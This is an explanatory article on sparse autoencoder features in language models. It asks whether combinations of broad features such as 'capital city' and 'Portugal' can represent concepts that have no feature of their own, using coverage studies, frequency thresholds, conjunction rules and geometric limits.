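# How combinations of sparse autoencoder features can represent concepts that have no feature of their own

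## What are sparse autoencoder features, and what does it mean for them to combine?

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for interpreting the internal activity of a neural network. As a network runs, it produces long lists of numbers that people can't interpret one number at a time. The sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. People can often describe in plain words what a feature responds to, such as text in Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

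A language model can answer questions about a city even when no feature in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary stands for that city. One explanation, the compositional reading, is that several broader features together specify the city. In a hypothetical example, if a feature for capital cities and a feature for Portugal are both active, only Lisbon fits both, so a dedicated feature (one whose main meaning is Lisbon) would add little. Whether real dictionaries work this way depends on what a feature is and what it means for two features to combine.

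### Neurons and directions

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has an activation vector for each token, often thousands of numbers long, which later layers use to predict the next token. Each vector is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. This view is useful because a direction in that space can represent a concept that no single number represents.

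A single neuron, a unit that outputs one number, can respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with 512 neurons and found one that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also searched for neurons with Arabic script among their twenty most strongly activating inputs. They found only one such neuron, and only one of its twenty inputs was Arabic. The model did represent Arabic script, but the direction the team eventually found for it had sizeable weights on 27 neurons.

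The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes small networks trained to compress a list of properties into fewer numbers and then recover the list using a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When a network had two numbers to store five properties, each present most of the time, it kept the two most important properties at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. As the properties became rarer, networks of this kind began to store extra ones along directions that were no longer at right angles. Because these directions overlap, one active property looks like a faint trace of several others. But rare properties seldom occur together, and the ReLU can filter out faint traces.

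Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron has more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues calculate the prediction loss for a single on-off neuron when there are four equally likely contexts that never overlap. The loss is lower if the neuron fires on two of the contexts (about 0.7) than if it fires on one (about 0.8), so training favours a neuron with two meanings even when nothing is in superposition.

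"Feature" has two senses in this literature. Elhage and colleagues use it for a property that the network represents. In work on sparse autoencoders, it usually means a unit of the dictionary, whether or not that unit matches anything in the model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the dictionary's units "latents" to distinguish the two senses.

### The equations

If concepts lie along overlapping directions and only a few are present at once, it should be possible to work the directions out from a large number of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two layers, an encoder and a decoder. It approximates an activation vector x as

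x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the activation value of that feature, which is zero or positive. The encoder computes the activation value:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The vector wᵢ determines which inputs activate the feature, and the number cᵢ sets how closely an input must match wᵢ to do so. When the feature is active, it adds a second vector to the sum.

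Call the whole sum x̂. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. When Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, they trained the autoencoder to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term, the sparsity penalty, penalises activation, so that training leaves most features at zero on any given token. It includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation value and lengthening every direction to match. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

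The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 of them were active, which is less than one in 100,000. In all three of their dictionaries, the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Up to about a third of the variance could therefore be in the reconstruction error, which no combination of the dictionary's features can represent.

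The features with non-zero activation on an input form its active set, and the average size of that set is called L0. Any combination that specifies Lisbon must be drawn from the active set. Newer designs control L0 more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest activation values and zeroes the others, while a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes any value below it. *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection by McDougall and colleagues for Google's Gemma 3 models, offers dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features with L0 targets between 10 and 150. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that training with too low an L0 favors merging concepts that tend to occur together.

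Whether a concept has its own feature also depends on the size of the dictionary and, to a large extent, on how often the concept occurs in the data. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in a dictionary of 16,384.

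### How features get their names

Training does not name the features. Someone has to collect the texts on which a feature fires, propose a description, and check whether the description predicts where the feature fires on other texts. Bricken and colleagues had a team member rate how interpretable features and neurons were, across the full range of activation strengths, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable.

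Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so language models now do most of the labelling. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline that uses language models to write and score feature descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports using this pipeline to label 540 features for about $50, including $45 for scoring.

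The Arabic-script feature matches its label closely but not perfectly. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share was only 25% when the feature was barely active and rose to 98% at high activation. In a random sample, the feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", but another Arabic-script feature was active on all five. A concept that seems to have its own feature can therefore be spread over several.

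Labels are also much coarser than features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examines 722 features that people had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The annotators had used only 235 distinct labels, 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The features come from several layers of two models, so some of the repetition may reflect one property that recurs from layer to layer, but a label still doesn't identify a single feature. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on failures of automated labelling, points out that features have no ground-truth explanations and that the standard scores can disagree about the same label. The labels "capital city" and "Portugal" are therefore not enough to establish that two features together represent Lisbon. The activations have to show that the two features are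 active together on Lisbon and not on Porto or Madrid.

### Coloured shapes

A much simpler system makes it easiest to see how features combine. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, borrows examples that Thorpe devised in 1989 to show how neurons that are either on or off might represent coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen coloured shapes.

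With four colours and four shapes, a local code has sixteen neurons, one for each pair, such as red and square. A compositional code has eight neurons, one for each colour and each shape, and represents a red square by switching on "red" and "square". A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns, one for each coloured shape, but no neuron in this code represents anything on its own.

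The local code uses more units, but it gives later parts of the network the most flexibility. A later neuron that takes a weighted sum of the sixteen units can respond to any set of coloured shapes, for instance to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. A weighted sum over the compositional code cannot pick out that set, because it gives each coloured shape a score equal to its colour's weight plus its shape's weight. The scores of the black circle and the white triangle therefore add up to the same total as the scores of the black triangle and the white circle, so the first pair cannot both be above a threshold while the second pair are both below it. A weighted sum over the compositional code can still pick out a single conjunction, which is the kind of rule the compositional reading needs. With a weight of 1 on "red", a weight of 1 on "square" and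 a threshold of 1.5, the later neuron fires on red squares and nothing else.

Olah argues that placing the three codes on one scale from concentrated to spread out conflates two different strategies, composition and superposition, which compete for the same capacity. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, each of the 2ⁿ combinations needs its own pattern, so n can be no larger than m. If the items never occur together, each pattern can stand for a different item, and the layer can store 2ᵐ of them. Ten neurons can therefore hold ten freely combining features or 1,024 items that exclude one another. In the second case, however, retrieving an item takes a non-linear step, and a weighted sum can no longer select most colours or shapes.

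Real networks can mix the strategies when combinations are limited. If only a few features are ever active at once, most combinations never occur, so the patterns they would have used can store more features. Thorpe's fourth code takes this approach. It still represents a coloured shape by combining a colour and a shape, but it represents green with neurons A and B together and square with neurons D and E together, so each feature is a direction rather than a single neuron.

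A sparse autoencoder assumes this mixed arrangement. Its dictionary has far more features than the activation has dimensions, only a few features are active at once, and its decoder adds up the active ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest, as an illustration and not a measured result, that the activation at the token "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". But the equation for x̂ also allows a dictionary to rebuild the same activation with a single Canada feature whose decoder direction equals that sum, much as the local code gives a red square its own neuron. The equation alone does not determine which of the two a trained dictionary will contain.

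Olah also warns about linear probes, which are weighted sums of units that a researcher fits to predict some concept. In the local code, a probe for "red" succeeds perfectly by putting a weight on each of the four red neurons and ignoring the other twelve, but Olah thinks it is wrong to say that the code has a red feature. A probe for "black circle or white triangle", or for any other arbitrary list of coloured shapes, would succeed just as well. Success with "red" is therefore no sign that the code groups red things together, because the researcher chose the group and the probe's weights combined its members.

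### Three claims

The same caution applies when a researcher adds up broad features to recover a specific concept. The claim that features for capital cities and for Portugal specify Lisbon can mean three things, and each needs a different test.

Saying that a combination of features represents a concept can mean that the reconstruction contains the information about it. For Lisbon, this would mean that the city can still be told apart from other places after the activation x is replaced by its reconstruction x̂. That may not be possible even when x clearly distinguishes Lisbon, because the distinguishing information may lie in the reconstruction error. A missing or inactive Lisbon feature doesn't show whether x̂ contains the information. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against equating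 an inactive feature with absent information, since a dictionary can distribute a concept over several features or represent a broader property through a more specialised feature.

It can also mean that a simple rule over a few features recovers the concept, which is a stronger requirement. The information might be present in x̂ but take hundreds of features and finely tuned weights to extract, in which case we wouldn't describe Lisbon as "capital" plus "Portugal". The natural test is a sparse probe, a simple classifier that reads only a small number of features, scored on examples that weren't used to choose those features. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that researchers should compare this probe with an ordinary one trained on the original activations, to show what the dictionary contributes.

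Finally, it can mean that the model itself uses the combination. The later layers of a language model receive x and don't use the dictionary. The model might have its own direction for Lisbon, which a dictionary too small to include it approximates with the two nearest broad features. The rule would then work perfectly but describe the dictionary rather than the model's computation. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need interventions such as steering, in which they change a feature's activation while the model runs and observe the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a feature's role in the computation. They consider it weak evidence when features are active together, and moderate evidence when a targeted change has the predicted effect. For stronger support, they ask for inputs that differ only in the relevant meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and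 tests of other routes by which the model could have reached the same answer.

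## Why do some concepts a model knows have no feature of their own?

Templeton and colleagues suggested, almost in passing, that combinations of features might represent concepts that have no feature of their own. They were trying to find out how many of the concepts Claude 3 Sonnet knows have a feature in their dictionaries. Many had none, and the team thought this was mainly because the dictionaries were too small.

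### The search for features

For each concept, the team gave the model a short prompt ending with the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five features with the highest activations on the last token and had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each one responds to. A human rater then judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to.

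The rater's rule sometimes depended on small differences in wording. The explanation "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a match for Feynman, but with "especially" in place of "such as", it just barely did. The team says most cases were clearer.

The paper also lists the top five features for "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The strongest is a dedicated feature for that bridge. The others fire on the word "bridge" in several languages, on phrases that contain "Golden Gate", on the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and on the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A dedicated feature can therefore be active alongside broad features that represent much of the same information.

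Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But in the dictionary of 34 million features, the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, which leaves about 13 without one.

Some of those 13 may have a feature that the search missed. If 250 features are active on a token, the top five are only 2% of them, and the team notes that the strongest features on a prompt often respond to syntax, punctuation or particular words. In a different experiment, the team gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball and measured which features affected the answer, "Sacramento". The feature for the Lakers, Bryant's team, was among the five most influential but ranked only 70th by activation across the prompt, and the California feature ranked 97th. That ranking covers the whole prompt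 rather than just its last token, but it shows that a relevant feature can be far from the top.

The California feature also fires most strongly on the text after the word "California", not on the word itself. If a borough's feature behaved this way, a prompt that ended at the borough's name could fail to reveal it. A feature's automatic explanation could also be too vague to count, even when the feature is specific.

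The rater's rule can also make coverage look too high, because a feature for only part of a concept counts as a match. For example, a feature for Camden Market would count as a match for Camden. The true share of boroughs with a dedicated feature could therefore be higher or lower than the estimated 60%.

The dictionaries also cover only the middle layer of the model, which may not have a separate direction for each borough. Claude 3 Sonnet can list the boroughs, so their names are stored somewhere in the network, but this doesn't show that the middle layer has a separate direction for Bexley when the model processes the word "Bexley".

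### How common a concept has to be

To see what determines whether a concept has a feature, Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They used only single-word names with few other common meanings, and estimated how often each name occurs by searching text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements mentioned often almost always had a feature, while those mentioned rarely or never did not. The frequency at which features began to appear was roughly the same in all four categories.

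That frequency depends on how many features are alive. The team counted a feature as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the largest dictionary was dead, which left about 12 million alive features. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a feature at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive features. When the team multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

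For the largest dictionary, this means slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. At roughly three English words to four tokens, that is about nine million words, or a hundred novels. A concept mentioned once per hundred novels therefore has about an even chance of having its own feature. The table gives the same calculation for all three dictionaries, using the reported shares of dead features.

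| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Alive features | One over alive features | Mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 in 1.03 million tokens | about 970 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | about 370 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million tokens | about 85 |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but its threshold is only about 11 times lower because many of its features are dead.

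These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The team searched for each name with a space on both sides, which counts the verb "lead" as the metal and misses a name followed by a comma. The number of alive features is also uncertain, because a feature that fires on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never firing in a 10-million-token sample, and the test would then count it as dead.

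Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple model of why common concepts get features first. In its simplest version, each concept is either present or absent, and the concepts' directions don't overlap. When a concept without a feature occurs, the dictionary fails to rebuild it, at a loss of 1. With a feature, the loss is only the sparsity penalty λ. If concept i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, giving it a feature lowers the average loss by

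pᵢ(1 − λ)

Giving a concept its own feature reduces the autoencoder's training loss most when the concept is common, so the best dictionary with N features has one for each of the N most common concepts and none for the rest.

Zipf's law would then explain why the threshold falls in proportion to 1/N as the dictionary grows. Under this law, the nth most common item has a frequency of about c/n, where c is a constant, so the rarest concept with a feature has a frequency of about c/N. The law would not explain why c should be close to one. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law only as speculation.

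This evidence doesn't show whether a concept has to appear often in the dictionary's training data or in the model's. The dictionaries' training data closely resembled Claude's own, and Templeton and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. If the shortage of examples affects only the dictionary, the model may still have a direction for a rare borough that the dictionary failed to learn. If it affects the model, there may be no such direction, and the model would have to represent the borough some other way, perhaps by a combination of other directions.

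### Would a larger dictionary find the rest?

Templeton and colleagues take the missing boroughs as a sign that Claude contains many more features than they found, and that larger dictionaries might extract them. They think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of the full number.

By the team's frequency rule, a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is 85 times as many as their largest dictionary has. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples, the training data would also have to grow 85-fold. The computation required scales with the number of features times the number of training steps, so it would rise about 7,000-fold. The team expects that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training the model did, and they call for more efficient methods.

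Better training can recover some of the wasted capacity. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), up to 90% of the features in a large dictionary can be dead if nothing is done to prevent it, but a combination of techniques kept the share to 7% in a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4. That left about 15 million alive features, more than in the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

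However, a dictionary with more alive features does not necessarily represent more concepts. Michaud and colleagues also consider properties that vary continuously, which occupy a curve or a surface (a feature manifold) instead of a single direction. When they trained small dictionaries on points around a circle, extra features kept lowering the loss by dividing the circle into shorter arcs. A dictionary might therefore use its new features to divide a common property more finely while rare concepts still have no feature of their own.

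The number of properties that get a feature depends on two exponents. Suppose the frequency of the ith most common property falls as i^−(1+α), and using n features for a property leaves a loss of n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of properties with at least one feature grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the number of these properties per feature falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation, where the most common property was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, only 3 million properties had a feature in a dictionary of 100 million features.

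Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this, because nobody has measured either exponent for a real network. In some of their experiments, the points also varied in their distance from the centre, and extra features soon stopped reducing the loss. If real manifolds have that shape, they may not prevent rarer concepts from getting features of their own.

Chance also affects which concepts get a feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors both pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama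 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. In a smaller model, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of eight others.

Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings, so one training run can miss an interpretable feature that another run finds. Features that fired rarely were the least likely to recur, as one would expect near a frequency threshold. The result may apply less strongly to Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, which used a ReLU with a penalty on activation, because Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries of this type were more consistent across runs than TopK ones. Even so, the absence of a Bexley feature from one dictionary is weak evidence that the method can't find one.

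### Later measurements of coverage

Coverage can also rise with dictionary size because a larger dictionary has more features that might match a concept by chance. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures this effect on AlphaEarth, a system that represents places on the Earth's surface as lists of numbers. The paper counts how many of 159 reference classes at least one feature can tell apart from the rest, with a score of at least 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A trained dictionary of 1,024 features covered 140 classes, but an untrained random one of the same size and sparsity covered 120. Random dictionaries covered about eight times as many classes when they grew from 64 to 1,024 features. The original AlphaEarth numbers, without a dictionary, covered 151.

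The gap was wider at a stricter cut-off of 0.65, with 116 classes for the trained dictionary and 88 for the random one. Templeton and colleagues reported no random baseline for their coverage study, but their standard was much stricter than either cut-off because an explanation had to single out the concept. So lucky matches are unlikely to account for much of the 60%.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found the same inflation in dictionaries for image models. They compared features with attributes that people had annotated, such as the pattern on a bird's belly, and subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary to correct for chance matches. Small groups of features matched the attributes better than single features did. A group counted as active if any one of its features was active, so it can capture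 a concept that the dictionary has split into narrower features, but it doesn't test whether a concept is represented by several broad features being active together.

All these studies measure coverage against a list that people drew up. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that nobody has a full list of the concepts in a language model, so they use reconstruction quality as a stand-in for completeness. In their framework, each concept ideally has exactly one feature. A dictionary with no Bexley feature is incomplete by that standard, but if it could rebuild the Bexley activation accurately from broad features, its reconstruction score would be just as good as if it had one.

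### Several features in place of one

In a single sentence, Templeton and colleagues write that the reconstruction x̂ may still contain information about a concept with no dedicated feature, because the model can use several related features "compositionally" to refer to it. This combines two claims, that x̂ contains the information and that the model uses the combination of features. The team tested neither claim on the boroughs that had no feature of their own.

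In a footnote, the team gives a hypothetical example in which features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. The team doesn't claim to have found either feature. New York City is also unlikely to lack its own feature, since people write about it far more often than once in 12 million tokens.

The example works only if "large" is strict enough to exclude Buffalo. "Non-capital" rules out Albany, the state capital, but Buffalo, the state's second-largest city, has more than a quarter of a million people and isn't a capital. If the feature for large non-capital cities fires on Buffalo at all, both features are active on both Buffalo and New York City, so the conjunction doesn't distinguish them.

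Activation strength could solve the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "large non-capital city" activates at 8 on New York City and 2 on Buffalo, while "in New York state" activates at 5 on both. A rule that requires both features to be active accepts both cities. If the rule also requires "large non-capital city" to activate above 5, it accepts only New York City. The reconstruction x̂ also preserves the difference between the cities, because their versions of x̂ differ by 6 times the decoder direction of "large non-capital city".

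This solution assumes that the activation value increases with the size of the city, which may not be true. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a value might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. If the value reflects confidence, a sentence that is plainly about Buffalo could produce a high value. A feature for the Great Lakes could also separate the cities, since it should be active on Buffalo but not on New York City. The rule for New York City would then require two features to be active and the Great Lakes feature to be inactive.

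The London boroughs are harder to represent this way, because features for London and for boroughs would be active on all 32 and could not distinguish Bexley from Havering. About 13 boroughs lack their own feature. To give each of these a unique on-off pattern, the dictionary would need at least four more features that vary among them, since three features allow only eight patterns. Those features might represent south London or places on the Thames, for example. Fewer features could be enough if their activation strengths were also used, but any two boroughs would still have to differ on at least one feature.

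A larger dictionary with a Bexley feature would not rule out the compositional reading, because a dictionary can give a single feature to something the model builds from several directions, as in the Canada example. Checking where the information about Bexley goes when the dictionary has no feature for it would help separate the explanations. In Michaud and colleagues' simplest model, all of it ends up in the reconstruction error. On the compositional reading, enough of it stays in x̂ to distinguish Bexley from the other boroughs, and a sparse probe that reads a few broad features should find it.

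## How well can a small set of broad features identify a named concept?

A dictionary without a Bexley feature might still have features for London, boroughs, and places on the Thames. Whether these features can identify Bexley depends partly on the rule used to combine them. Researchers have tried several rules, and a high score means something different under each.

### Rules for combining features

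The strictest rule, a conjunction, accepts a token only when every chosen feature is active, while the loosest accepts a token when at least one is active. The loose rule suits a concept that the dictionary splits across several features, for instance if one feature fires on Lisbon in travel writing and another in football reports.

A weighted sum is more flexible. It multiplies each activation value by a weight uᵢ, adds up the results, and accepts the token if the total exceeds a threshold t:

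Σᵢ uᵢ fᵢ(x) > t

If two on-off features each have a weight of 1, a threshold of 1.5 requires both to be active, as with Olah's red squares, and a threshold of 0.5 requires only one. A negative weight makes a feature count against the concept, as the Great Lakes feature did in the New York City example.

A weighted sum of two broad features does not necessarily test for both, because activations vary in strength and one strong feature can make up for a missing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "capital city" and "Portugal" both activate at 4 on Lisbon, while "capital city" activates at 9 on Paris and "Portugal" stays at 0. With weights of 1, Paris scores 9 and Lisbon 8, so any threshold that accepts Lisbon also accepts Paris. Doubling the weight on "Portugal" puts Lisbon ahead, 12 to 9, but a sentence about Porto that activates only "Portugal", at 7, would then score 14.

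A sparse probe learns its weights from labelled examples. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares more than 200 dictionaries, computes each feature's average activation on texts with the concept and on texts without it. It then fits a linear classifier to the k features whose two averages differ most, where k is 1, 2 or 5. Because this method ranks features one at a time, it can miss a feature that is useful only alongside others. For example, if the concept is New York City, a Great Lakes feature would be inactive on texts about the city and on nearly all other texts. Both of its averages would be close to zero, so the probe would probably never include it.

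When a probe's score rises with k, the extra features may be narrowing down a broad class or collecting the pieces of a split concept. Only the first fits the compositional reading, and we can't tell from the score which is happening.

### What a conjunction gains and loses

In another invented example, a concept occurs on 100 tokens in a text of a million tokens. The table shows how well two broad features identify it, alone and together. Precision is the share of accepted tokens on which the concept occurs, and recall is the share of the concept's tokens that are accepted.

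| Rule | Tokens accepted | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A is active | 10,000 | 95 | about 1% | 95% | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Feature B is active | 4,000 | 90 | about 2% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Both are active | 120 | 86 | 72% | 86% | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Precision improves so much because the two features are rarely wrong on the same tokens. A fires wrongly on 9,905 tokens and B on 3,910, but they share only 34 of these errors. If the errors were independent across the million tokens, we would expect about 39 shared errors. Features with related meanings, such as "London" and "borough", would probably share many more. If A and B were both active on 1,000 tokens, including the same 86 correct ones, precision would be 8.6%.

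The last two columns give the scores that most studies report. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. AUC is the probability that a random example of the concept scores higher than a random example of something else, with ties counting as half. The conjunction has the lowest AUC here because A's 9,905 errors are only 1% of the tokens outside the concept, so they hardly affect A's score. A rule can therefore have a very high AUC and still be almost useless for picking out a rare concept.

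Adding a feature to a conjunction can't raise recall and usually lowers it. If five features each fire on 90% of the concept's tokens and their misses are independent, all five fire together on 0.9⁵, or 59%, of those tokens. The figure would be 90% if all five missed the same tokens, and only 50% if no two features missed the same token. The misses may well follow a pattern, since feature absorption can stop a broad feature from firing on particular cases. If the misses are independent, requiring at least four of the five features instead of all five would raise recall from 59% to 92%, but it would also produce more false positives.

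### When a combination must fail

No rule can recover information that the features don't carry. Let v be the vector that a concept adds to the activation. We can split it into a part that the active features can rebuild and a remainder:

v = Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ + r

Each aᵢ is the amount of one decoder direction in v, and the remainder r is at right angles to all of these directions. The reconstruction error includes r, so if r makes up most of v, the reconstruction loses most of the concept.

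A small remainder can contain all the information that distinguishes two concepts. Suppose the vectors for Bexley and Havering both consist of 3 times a London direction, 2 times a borough direction, and a remainder of length 1 that differs between them. If the two decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the reconstruction keeps 13/14 of each vector's squared length, or 93%. If both boroughs also produce the same activation values, their reconstructions are identical, so a probe on x̂ could not tell them apart, while a probe on x could use the remainders to do so. In a real dictionary, the encoder vectors can differ from the decoder directions, so the remainder might shift the activation values and make the two reconstructions slightly different.

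A conjunction of features can also fail to identify a concept because of the concept's shape. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of points in activation space. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a conjunction of ReLU features is active in a region with several flat sides. Such a region is always convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

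They set three standards for how well a conjunction captures a concept:

- Detection requires the region to cover the concept, whatever else it covers.
- Separation also requires it to exclude every other point in the data.
- Approximation requires a close fit even in the empty space around the data, which matters for inputs unlike any in the data.

For separation, let C be the concept's points, D all the other points, and Conv(C) the smallest convex region that contains C. With a finite set of points, the conditions are:

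- one feature can separate the concept if and only if Conv(C) and Conv(D) don't overlap;
- a conjunction of several features can separate it if and only if no point of D lies in Conv(C).

On a map of Spain, other cities surround Madrid, so no single straight line can separate it from all of them, but a few lines together can enclose it. No number of straight lines can enclose all the coastal cities and leave Madrid out, because any convex region that contains them all also contains Madrid.

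A conjunction of features can approximate a concept as closely as we like only if the concept is convex, apart from differences too small to measure. For smooth convex concepts in n dimensions, the proven limit on the error shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(n−1)), where m is the number of features. Halving this limit takes twice as many features in three dimensions and 32 times as many in eleven.

These results assume that we can place the boundaries wherever we like. They don't show that training will put them in useful places. Similarly, a dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs, but many of those pairs may never be active together, and others may identify nothing of interest.

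### Conjunctions in trained dictionaries

Zhang and colleagues tested trained dictionaries by ranking features on their individual F1 scores for a concept and taking conjunctions of the top one, two, three and so on. They used artificial clusters of points, photographs from ten object classes, and sentences from Yelp reviews with one to five stars. Existing models first turned each photograph and sentence into a single vector.

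| Concept | Dictionary | F1 with one feature | F1 with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial cluster surrounded by others | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven features) |
| The same cluster | TopK | 0.441 | 0.958 (three features) |
| Tench, a fish | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 (five features) |
| One-star reviews | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 (three features) |

The gains from combining features range from very large to slight, and they depend on how many features are active at once. In very sparse dictionaries, different features tended to cover different parts of a concept, so adding a feature to the conjunction mostly lowered recall. With more features active, F1 typically rose at first as the conjunction excluded false positives, then fell as recall dropped. In the densest dictionaries, excluding the false positives took many broad features.

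A conjunction of features can help identify a concept even when a single feature could be enough. An easier artificial cluster was separable with a single boundary, and in some dictionaries one feature identified it perfectly. In another dictionary, the best single feature had an F1 of only 0.475, while three features together reached 0.996. The need for several features can therefore come from a poorly placed boundary in the dictionary rather than from the concept itself.

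Among ReLU dictionaries, a conjunction of features scored best for 13 of the 15 photograph and review classes. When Zhang and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK dictionaries together, a single TopK feature scored best for 12 of the 15. Only a limited number of TopK features can be active at once, so whether one is active depends on the others. The region of inputs where it is active can therefore have a more complicated shape than a single flat boundary allows.

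In the test closest to the Bexley case, the dictionary's training data contained no tench, a kind of fish, so the dictionary had no examples from which to learn a tench feature. Combinations of features learned from the other classes could still partly detect tench. This supports the claim that a few features can recover a concept missing from the dictionary's training data. It doesn't show how the image model represents tench, because that model was already trained and may have had its own direction for it.

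Zhang and colleagues also examined pairs of features in 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For 31% of pairs, they found a rule that described the tokens on which both features were active with an F1 above 0.7. They found such a rule for tokens on which one feature was active without the other in only 1–4% of pairs. Some conjunctions had the meaning one would expect from their parts. For example, a feature for ancient names and one for outdated words were both active on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". Other conjunctions had no apparent meaning, even when the two features were active together unusually often.

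### Bird attributes

Klotz and colleagues tested groups of features on bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes. Their method first picks the feature that best matches an attribute, giving more weight to precision than to recall. It then sets aside the images that this feature accounts for, finds the best match for the rest, and repeats until adding another feature no longer improves F1.

Groups of up to three features identified attributes better than single features did, in all four types of dictionary and for both image models. Every dictionary still scored well below a linear probe on the original image vectors. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features, half of the attributes used no more than five.

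The choice of features mattered a great deal. In one comparison on photographs of everyday objects, groups of the ten features with the best individual scores had chance-corrected F1 scores of 0.08 in a dictionary of 256 features and 0.16 in one of 2,048. The paper's step-by-step method scored 0.34 and 0.40 with the same limit of ten, because it added only features that covered something new.

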